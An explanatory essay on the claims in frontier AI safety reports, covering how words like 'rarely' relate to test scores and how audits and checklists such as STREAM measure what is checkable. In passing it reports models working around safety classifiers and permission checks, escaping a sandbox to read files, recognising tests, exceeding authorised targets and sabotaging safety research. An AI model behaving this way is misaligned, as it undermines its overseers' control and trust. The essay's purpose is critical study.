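# Qualitative and quantitative claims in frontier AI safety reports

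## What frontier AI safety reports contain and what their claims assert

In frontier AI safety reports, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models describe what dangers they tested for, what they found, and why they consider a model fit to release. The companies write and publish these reports themselves. A *safety framework* is the standing policy on which a company's other reports are based. It names the severe risks the company tracks and sets thresholds, which are results chosen in advance that would change the company's verdict on a model. A *system card*, which some developers call a model card or model report, accompanies a particular model and reports tests of its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. In a *risk report*, a developer estimates the overall level of risk across one or more models and argues for that estimate.

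Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It also publishes a system card with each release and a risk report at intervals. In each card, it explains whether the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 follows this pattern. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate the model's risks before deployment. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the International AI Safety Report showing that twelve leading companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

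The form goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed that developers attach a short document to each trained model, stating its intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. The paper's examples were modest systems, such as a classifier that detects smiling faces in photographs.

Frontier AI safety reports have become long. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), published in the newsletter Free Systems, covers 22 model and system cards containing about 476,000 words, an average of about 21,600 each. The system cards alone average about 30,700 words. Some developers report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. xAI published its first extensive card only with Grok 4.6, in August 2026. The accompanying index, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers, including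 Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek.

These reports inform decisions about whether to release a model and, often, on what terms. Anthropic released its September 2026 model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. OpenAI also uses its assessments to set rules inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company tightened security around the model's files after determining that the model might reach the Critical level for cyber capability, and that it now requires an alignment evaluation before staff can use such a model. Regulators have an interest too, since Anthropic uses a companion framework to meet its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic ran most of the tests in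 its card itself, so anyone relying on the card depends heavily on how the company words its findings.

### Five kinds of claim

Sentences of very different standing sit side by side in these documents.

| Kind of claim | Example | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test with images; human experts averaged 0.221 | Anthropic |
| Description of behaviour | GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
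| Capability verdict | Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon | Anthropic |
| Safeguard verdict | The safeguards on GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | OpenAI |
| Overall risk level | Catastrophic risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons is "low, but still not negligible" | Anthropic |

Safety reports contain test scores, which an outsider with the same materials could in principle reproduce by repeating a defined procedure, and descriptions of behaviour, which summarise many observations in a phrase, sometimes accompanied by a figure. Anthropic writes of "rare cases" in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and says these and related incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. OpenAI supports its description of Astra as "better aligned"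 partly with a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

In a capability verdict, the developer places the model above or below a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for AI self-improvement and for biological and chemical capability (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A safeguard verdict concerns the protections around the model. An overall risk level must combine these verdicts with assumptions about who might misuse the model and how it might go wrong unprompted. This can take many steps. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, one of which is that "expected harm from known misalignment is low". An error in a test that supports one such claim can make the overall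 risk level wrong.

### From a score to a verdict

A score records what happened in a test. A verdict is a claim that the evidence settles a decision, for example that a model is safe enough to release. Vishwarupe and colleagues draw the line here. By their definition, an author makes a frontier AI safety claim by stating in print that a very capable general-purpose model is safe, that people can control it or that its developer has reduced its risks to society, provided that governments, standards bodies or buyers are likely to rely on the statement. Such a claim is *normative* in their terms, because its author asserts that the model is safe enough or that the mitigations are adequate. They contrast it with the bare statement that a model achieves some percentage on a benchmark, which they call descriptive. (Descriptive claims can of course come in words as well: "rarely deceptive" describes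 a model without giving any figure.)

Their test classifies a claim by how it is used. A claim is normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, that a threshold has been crossed or that a mitigation is adequate. So "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts" is a plain result when it is only reported, but becomes normative when it is the main support for a release. The proposal concerns papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, but the distinction applies readily to system cards.

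Vishwarupe and colleagues also sort safety claims by the evidence a checker would need:

- For a refusal rate on harmful prompts, the checker needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact model version.
- For a claim that training cut toxic output by 80%, the checker needs the training set-up and the earlier model.
- For a summary of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, the checker needs the protocol and the threshold with its rationale.
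- For a claim that the model withstands 99% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat its safeguards), the checker needs the jailbreaks and the rubric.
- For a conclusion such as "low risk to critical infrastructure", the checker needs the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the raters' qualifications.

They argue that reproducibility falls as the stakes rise, from "high" for standard image-recognition results to "near zero" for a model card's conclusion about systemic risk. They want the limit on how strong a claim can be to depend on how much of its evidence outsiders can check. The pattern is plausible, but the grades are verbal judgements that draw on two transparency indices. Audits that count supported and unsupported claims test the pattern more directly.

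Anthropic's biology findings show how much a verdict can depend on judgement as well as scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had marked as notable. From these and other results, the company concluded that the model "may cross" its lower threshold, for significant help with known weapons, and applied the matching protections. It judged that the model falls short of the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. Its summary cites weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These reasons are sensible, but the verdict isn't calculated from them, so a reader who weighed them differently could not use a figure to settle the disagreement.

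Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, agreed with the same verdict on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) what higher number would have triggered the threshold. In one exercise for that model, graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cut-off, nobody outside the company can tell whether a 4 would have changed the decision, or only an 8. A verdict also depends on how much risk is acceptable, which test results cannot determine.

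### What "rarely" leaves open

Suppose a report claims that "the model rarely deceives users", based on a test in which an automated grader, a second AI model that reads transcripts, flagged 12 of 1,000 conversations as deceptive. One reader may take "rarely" to mean one conversation in fifty and another one in a million, so writing "1.2%" instead helps, but it leaves most of the important questions unanswered.

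An *error rate* is how often a measuring instrument, such as a grader, gives the wrong answer. Missed cases and false alarms need separate rates. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations would flag about ten of 1,000 conversations even if none contained deception, so the 12 flags might nearly all be false alarms. If the grader instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the real deceptions, the true number of deceptive conversations is closer to 24.

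It also matters which conversations the developer tested. The *base rate* is how common a behaviour is in the population of interest, here everyday conversations with users. If the developer wrote the 1,000 conversations to tempt the model into lying, the rate of lying in them does not estimate the base rate. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that the error rates from one set of safety tests do not represent average traffic, because it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. By contrast, OpenAI estimated that in ordinary use 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs.

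A *comparator* is what the developer measures a result against, such as an earlier model, human experts or people working without AI. A deception rate of 1.2% is an improvement if the previous model deceived users in 5% of the same conversations, but a regression if it did so in 0.2%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. On its own, the 0% result might mean only that the test was easy.

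A measured rate also depends partly on which conversations happened to be sampled. An *uncertainty interval* is a range of values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For 12 flags in 1,000 conversations, or 1.2%, the interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.1% by Wilson's formula, a standard method. Three flags in 250 conversations give the same rate but a wider interval, from about 0.4% to 3.5%. The interval accounts only for chance in sampling. A poor grader or a badly chosen set of conversations can shift the whole range away from the true rate without making the interval any wider.

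Finally, a claim should be *falsifiable*, meaning precise enough that a specified observation would refute it. "Rarely deceives users" is hard to refute because the developer can always call the latest count rare. The developer could instead claim that "in 10,000 conversations drawn at random from the first month of use, trained reviewers will find fewer than 50 in which the model asserts something that its own written reasoning treats as false." Finding 50 or more would refute this claim. To write it, the developer must also decide what counts as deceiving, which reporting "1.2%" does not require.

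### Why a number is not enough, and what a single case can prove

Precise figures can still mislead. When Anthropic updated the software behind its virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader could not have known that from either pair of scores.

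Some figures are hard to interpret because of what they measure. In the card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording leaves the real prevalence unclear, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The missing estimate is the more serious problem, because the 43% figure doesn't show how much better the model behaved when it suspected a test. A small improvement would barely affect the audit's findings, but a large one would make its reassuring results much weaker evidence.

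Evidence without numbers is useful for showing that something is possible. During external testing, one of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it proves that the model could do it under the conditions of that test, even if a thousand later runs produced no escape. How much a transcript like this establishes depends on whether it is complete, what instructions the model had, which safeguards were on, and whether something more ordinary, such as a misconfigured tool, explains the behaviour.

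Qualitative findings can also show how a failure happens. Testers who worked with Mythos 5.1 on biology and chemistry reported scaling errors of an order of magnitude and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. These details are probably more informative about the danger than the biology experts' median rating of 2 out of 4 for the model's usefulness. OpenAI also shifted toward qualitative evidence when it revised the Astra card's section on "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it. To reduce confusion, the company removed a plot comparing metrics and added examples of the model's reasoning.

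None of this supports a claim about frequency. To go from "we saw this once" to "this is rare", a developer needs to report how many runs reviewers examined and how likely they were to have noticed another case.

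## How often audits find claims backed by checkable numbers

In most audits of AI documentation, only a minority of claims came with enough detail for an outsider to check them. But few of these audits looked at frontier safety reports, and the audits differed in what they counted. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often words such as "concerning" or "rarely" come with an error rate or a base rate. The evidence on that question is indirect and comes mainly from studies of how fully developers describe their tests and of how many claims a reader could verify.

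### A checklist applied to three frontier reports

The most detailed scoring of frontier reports used a checklist called STREAM, short for "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues introduced it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* in August 2025, after consulting experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version has 28 items in six categories and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure what a model can do in chemistry and biology.

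| Category | Items | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, results that would rule it in or out, a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the scoring method, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, the prompts and tools |
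| Performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs |
| Baselines | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there were none |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have overturned it, any notable disagreement |

Some items are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any single test. For example, a developer answers one set of three questions if it used human graders and a different set of three if it used an automated grader.

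STREAM covers several details that a word like "rarely" leaves out, including the comparator, the uncertainty and the evidence that would refute the conclusion. It is weaker on error rates. The summary checklist covers whether the developer compared an automated grader with human graders or with another automated one, but a developer could report that comparison without separating missed cases from false alarms. The checklist omits base rates. That is reasonable for a virology benchmark, which measures what a model can do, but a perfect score on STREAM would not show how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users. McCaslin and colleagues also limit the standard to the quality of reporting, so a developer could get a perfect score for clearly describing a poor test.

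Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all worked on STREAM, applied it two months later in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between April and June 2025. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. Some other companies had published nothing for their leading models, or too little to score, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was. However, all three companies had published before the checklist came out, so they could not have written their reports with it in mind.

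For most tests, two of the three researchers independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down why. Because time was short, only one researcher made the first pass through the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Partial credit required a minimum set of elements from a written rubric, and full credit required all or most of a longer set. A developer that withheld a detail as sensitive could still earn credit by including a statement from an outside party that had seen the detail.

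Even with partial credit, the scores were modest. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, a benchmark on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues also pooled the best example of each criterion from all the reports. Of the 23 criteria, 16 had been met at least partly by at least one company, eight of them fully, so developers could evidently have closed much of the gap by copying one another.

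All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but none reported both confidence intervals and human experts' scores. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its result but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no intervals.

None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria for any test. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question from the benchmark, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last is hard to write when a company weighs many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues suggest that some omissions reflect worries about security, commercial value or leaking test questions into training data. Those worries seem weakest for sample questions, because OpenAI had already published redacted examples in an earlier study and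 a single question reveals little of a benchmark.

Anthropic's report on Claude 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the questions required factual recall or planning, or whether a high-level summary was enough to earn a mark. Readers can learn little from a precise score, because nobody outside the company and its contractors knows what a correct answer demonstrates.

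Two further case studies concern figures that were accurate but easy to misread. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. It did somewhat better on every test, but this left open whether its abilities were dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They point out that the virology comparison is uneven, because the experts took a harder form of the test in which they had to pick out every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. The expert scores make Gemini's results more informative, but they also make it look better against the virologists than it might have if both had taken the same test.

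The same difference in format affected OpenAI's results. OpenAI used the single-answer form and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, ran both models on the harder form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier form may have become too easy to separate strong models. OpenAI was hardly negligent, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report. But even if both 59% figures were correct, readers could wrongly infer from them that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. This is why STREAM asks developers to explain how their version of a test differs from the standard one.

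### What is known about later reports

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the 2026 cards are long. But nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for any later report, so it is unclear whether developers have since met the seven missing criteria.

Reviewers have read later documents closely without scoring them. The Norwegian institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that 2026 card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because they depended on internal software, large computing budgets or model settings unavailable to the public. It reports similar practices at the other companies, and credits Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about how its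 models compare with others.

The Simula researchers also objected to the card's emphasis. The UK's AI security institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result, but in Simula's view "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". An audit that only recorded whether a number was present would give Anthropic credit here and miss this objection. The figure is also hard to interpret without a base rate, because a sevenfold rise could be from 0.1% to 0.7% of tasks or from 10% to 70%, which would call for very different responses.

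In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow how test results led to a release decision. Samadi thought this was easiest when a company separated the model's abilities from the risk that remained after safeguards, as Meta did for its Muse Spark model. Scorecards worked less well. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as "medium" risk overall because of its persuasion score, and Samadi warns that readers may remember the label but forget the threshold and test design behind it. This is a fair account of how a rating can become separated from its evidence, but a close reading of eight documents cannot show how often that happens.

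### Audits that count claims

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) assessed whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. On a custom six-field rubric, 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. Claims failed mainly because their wording was ambiguous, the test procedure was incompletely described, or readers lacked access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

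Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the figure is rough. With 13 successes in 61 claims, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about 13% to 33%. The choice of claims probably matters more. The audit sampled fewer than four claims per document across 16 documents, and a single system card can contain dozens of claims. An auditor who favoured headline conclusions could get a very different percentage from one who favoured benchmark scores, even with the same rubric and documents.

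In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule (2026) rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and 24 reports by HELM, a project that runs many models through common benchmarks. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the remaining 41.8% fell in between. Safety claims were less often well supported (26.3%) and more often unsubstantiated (28.1%).

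This gives only moderate support to the pattern that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed, in which claims become harder to reproduce as the stakes rise, because most cards on Hugging Face do not describe frontier models and few of their writers have a frontier company's staff or legal duties. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, which is about as narrow as it would be if all 412 claims were independent. Claims in the same card usually have the same writers and documentation habits, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

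*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full count of the claims in a frontier system card. It covers OpenAI's 60-page card for GPT-5. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, looked for statements about what the system could or could not do, or about threats that OpenAI had mitigated. They settled the list with a third expert in meetings that took about ten hours over three weeks. The final list had 74 claims, which the team traced to 22 implied requirements, such as "GPT-5 shall be fair".

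The evidence was spread very unevenly. Twenty-nine of the 74 claims concerned chemical and biological capability, while the only evidence on fairness was a single benchmark result. The team found no direct evidence for a requirement about ongoing research into emotional dependence on the model, because OpenAI had described an intention rather than a measurable behaviour. Nine of the 22 requirements, as the team phrased them, are met if GPT-5 matches or improves on earlier models. For example, GPT-5 could meet a requirement to deceive users at a lower rate than earlier models and still deceive them often.

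Khuu and colleagues also recorded whether OpenAI had defined its terms. OpenAI had defined "deception" and "jailbreak", but the annotators had to supply their own definitions of "safeguard" and "sycophantic behavior", and they took the one for sycophancy from Wikipedia. The definitions affected the count. OpenAI defined deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, so the annotators decided that a biased answer was not necessarily deceptive and did not link the claim about bias to the requirement on deception. With a looser, everyday definition, they would have found more evidence about deception in the same card. The study covers one card from August 2025, and the team did not record whether each claim came with an uncertainty interval or a grader's error rate.

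*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) came closer to auditing descriptive words, though in another field. Engineers often compress a model by storing its internal numbers less precisely, then describe the result as "near-lossless" or as showing "negligible degradation". Singh registered the sources and inclusion rule in advance and collected 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documentation, one of which the rule excluded. None of the other 16 came with a preset numerical margin for how large a difference would still count as equivalent. None came with question-by-question results for the tasks behind the claim, and five included too little information for any numerical assessment.

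One of Singh's experiments shows why a claim of equivalence needs a stated margin. Two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 mathematics questions, close enough that many people would call them equivalent. Yet 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong between the versions, and 8.5% changed from wrong to right. Singh calculates that, with this much disagreement, a test would need about 2,730 questions to establish equivalence within two percentage points. A safety claim that a new model is "no worse than" its predecessor can hide similar changes. A developer could report an unchanged overall refusal rate even though the model had started to comply with some dangerous requests and to refuse some harmless ones that it used to answer.

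Singh's audit tests whether the reported evidence for 16 claims is sufficient. Singh rightly calls none of them false, since an unsupported claim may still be true. The same applies to Chaudhury's and Mahule's results. A finding that 21% of claims are verifiable does not mean that the other 79% are wrong.

### Large collections of results and disclosures

Larger studies cover far more material but provide less detail about each claim. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 published results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software gathered the results from leaderboards, testing tools and community contributions, then checked each record for the settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these included the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, which carry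 out tasks over many steps, the software also checked for a plan of the evaluation and its limits.

The team grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings. No record of an agent test included the plan or the limits. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

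Such settings can have large effects. Singh raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the filter that extracted the final answer from the same output. But the 96.5% figure describes records in a database, and a leaderboard entry may omit a setting that the developer gave in a long report. The figure is therefore better evidence about the public record as a whole than about what a particular system card discloses.

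Reuel and colleagues also measured how much background information accompanied each benchmark, using 28 fields. The median benchmark had information for 10.7% of them. The team took much of this information from descriptions generated by an automated tool. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median partly reflects how many benchmarks the tool had covered.

Independent confirmation was rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. But developers were the sole source for only 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks and 12.5% for general ones. On this measure, high-stakes results depended less on developers' own reporting, contrary to the pattern Vishwarupe and colleagues describe. The dangerous-capability tests in system cards may well be different, since developers keep many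 of them private and outsiders can't run them.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether the company had disclosed a particular kind of information. The average score was 40.69, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed a wide range of evaluations, but they often said little about the methods and gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

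The overall score is a poor guide to safety claims, because most of the indicators concern other matters, such as training data, energy and usage policies. Only a few directly concern evidence for safety, such as whether the company released the code and prompts behind its risk evaluations and whether it measured the effect of its mitigations. The average score was 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues have since changed many indicators and assessed a different set of companies, so the fall does not reflect changes in company behaviour alone. Some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

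Weak statistical practice begins in the design of benchmarks, before developers report scores in system cards. *Measuring what matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 16% used statistical tests. A company that uses one of the remaining benchmarks has no established method for telling a real difference in scores from noise, though it can still add a confidence interval itself.

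Researchers have responded with more templates. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards, in which evaluators would report the context of their work, such as their computing resources, access to data and any independent review. Reuel and colleagues observe that most such formats have remained proposals.

### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

Combining these results into one estimate of how often AI claims are checkable would be a mistake, for the reasons shown in the table.

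| Audit | What it counts | What passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Reporting criteria for a single test | Full or partial credit | 26% to 55% in the four examples above |
| Chaudhury | Claims in developers' public documents | Verifiable from released information alone | 21% |
| Mahule | Claims in model cards and HELM reports | Top grade on a three-point scale | 38.1% |
| Singh | Claims that compression did no harm | A margin stated in advance | 0 of 16 |
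| Reuel and colleagues | One model's result on one metric | All basic settings recorded | 3.5% |
| Bean and colleagues | Benchmarks | Use of statistical tests | 16% |
| Wan and colleagues | Companies | Points for disclosures of all kinds | 40.69 out of 100 on average |

The simple average of the results from Chaudhury, Mahule and Reuel and colleagues is about 21%. Pooling all the items instead gives about 3.8%, because the 50,461 database records far outnumber the 473 claims. Neither figure describes any real set of documents. The choice of unit can also change the answer within one study. Reuel and colleagues found that scores from different parties diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold for 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several sources, but for 51.9% of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

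The standards also differ in strictness. A claim based on a clearly described test with private questions might earn partial credit under Reed and colleagues' standard but fail Chaudhury's. Results under one standard can't be converted to the other unless auditors have scored the same sample on both.

The best evidence on frontier safety reports specifically is still the scoring by Reed and colleagues, which covers three reports and one area of risk. It indicates that in spring 2025 even relatively open developers left out about half or more of the requested details for many of their tests. It is a weak basis for estimating a percentage for reports from late 2026.

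### How to audit descriptive words

None of these studies shows how often a descriptive claim comes with the figures needed to interpret it. Khuu and colleagues counted claims and checked definitions, and Singh checked one family of descriptive words against one statistical requirement. An audit could combine the two approaches, but its results would depend on four choices.

**Unit of analysis.** The individual claim is a better unit than the sentence. A claim is one property of one model that the developer describes in words, so "The model is capable and rarely deceptive" would count as two. If the same claim appears in the summary and again in the body, auditors should count it once and credit it with evidence from both places. Sentences are easy to count and can suit a study of tone, but a hedged sentence in a system card may be better supported than a confident one, and the evidence for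 it may be fifty pages away. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examined reports from tools that advise companies on the EU's AI law and found that 65% of sentences, on average, contained hedging. It notes that some of this hedging is appropriate, because compliance can depend on facts the tool does not have.

A word list can help auditors find claims. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compiled 536 terms from earlier sources, and three reviewers labelled 386 as adding uncertainty, 46 as adding certainty and 104 as neutral. A list for safety reports would also need words that assert a level, such as "low", "rare" and "robust". Any list will miss some claims, so human readers should search a random sample of the passages the list didn't flag and estimate how many it missed.

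Auditors should choose which developers, dates and types of document to sample before they start reading, as Singh did, or they may drift towards the most quotable examples. Free Systems' index of model cards would be a convenient place to start looking for documents. Auditors should then draw claims at random from each document. If they draw the same number from each, a short card counts as much as a long one, so they will need to weight the results by the number of claims in each document to describe claims in general.

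Adding documents is more useful than adding claims from the same document. Suppose auditors code 40 claims from each of 20 cards and find that 30% come with an uncertainty interval. If all 800 claims were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If claims within a card are correlated at 0.1, a modest level, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1, or 4.9. The sample then carries as much information as about 163 independent claims, and the margin becomes 7 points. Coding only 10 claims per card would raise the margin to just under 9 points but save three quarters of the work, which the auditors could use to code more cards.

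**Coding rules.** A single grade such as "well supported" hides which part of the evidence is missing. Separate yes-or-no fields avoid this.

| Field | Mark as present if the developer gives |
|---|---|
| Number | A count or rate for the behaviour described |
| Denominator | How many conversations, runs or questions it comes from |
| Comparator | A result for another model, for people or for a threshold on the same test |
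| Uncertainty | An interval and its level, such as 95% |
| Grader error | Separate rates for missed cases and false alarms |
| Base rate | An estimate for ordinary use |
| Refuting result | An observation that would have changed the description |

The earlier example of "rarely deceives users", with its 12 flags in 1,000 conversations, has a number and a denominator but lacks the other five. It would pass a loose rule that requires only "quantitative support".

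The rules also need a code for "not applicable". A test with one exact answer per question may not need a grader's judgement, and a claim that something is possible may need only one good transcript. When a developer withholds evidence for security reasons, auditors should give it a separate code and note whether an outside party has confirmed it. Otherwise they would treat caution about weapons information as carelessness.

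Auditors must also decide how far to look for evidence. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change from its earlier rating to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and refers readers to its August 2026 risk report. A coder could record the earlier rating as a comparator from the card alone, but would have to read the risk report to decide whether a number supports "low". An audit restricted to the card could wrongly mark the number as missing, while an audit that followed every link might never finish. A workable rule is to include any document that the developer names as the basis for the claim, and to record separately whether the evidence was in the card.

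At least two people should code each claim without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are "no", because raters would often agree by chance. Suppose two raters check 200 claims for grader error rates. Each says "yes" to 10 claims, but only 6 of those are the same. They both say "no" to 186, so they agree on 192 of the 200, or 96%. Two raters who each said "yes" at random 5% of the time would already agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

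Agreement among the three reviewers of the hedging terms was 0.72 on a multi-rater version of kappa. In Reuel and colleagues' study, two reviewers agreed more closely when sorting 730 published recommendations about evaluation, with values from 0.865 to 0.895 for the categories that allowed only one label. Agreement on the codes for descriptive claims would probably be towards the lower end of these results at first, because a rater must decide what "concerning" refers to before looking for its evidence. Auditors should therefore test the rules on a few cards excluded from the final sample, calculate agreement for each field and rewrite the rules that cause disagreement. After coding the main sample, they should publish every claim with its codes and the passage that supports them, and let developers point to evidence that the raters missed.

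## Tracing descriptive words in recent reports back to the evidence

A reader can find out what a word such as "rarely" is based on by starting from the word in a report's summary and working back to the observations behind it. Samadi works in the opposite direction, from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the developer's mitigations and the remaining risk. Starting from the word suits most readers better, because they read the summary first and may read little else. Both methods test the document rather than the model, a distinction Simula also drew in its analysis.

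### The procedure

1. Note the document's title, date and version, and which model the claim is about.
2. Mark each evaluative word in the summary, such as "rarely", "mixed" or "significantly safer".
3. Use the contents list to find the passage that supports the word, and open any other document that the developer cites as the basis for it.
4. Record the definition, the numerator and denominator, who or what graded the results, the uncertainty interval, the comparator and the threshold.
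5. Mark an item as missing only after checking all of those passages. If an item doesn't apply to the claim, record that instead.
6. Rewrite the claim so that it asserts only what the evidence supports.

The first step matters because developers revise these documents soon after release. A day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a Claude Opus 4.6 quotation that it had misattributed to Mythos Preview. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra card after six days, expanding the discussion of limitations and stressing that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

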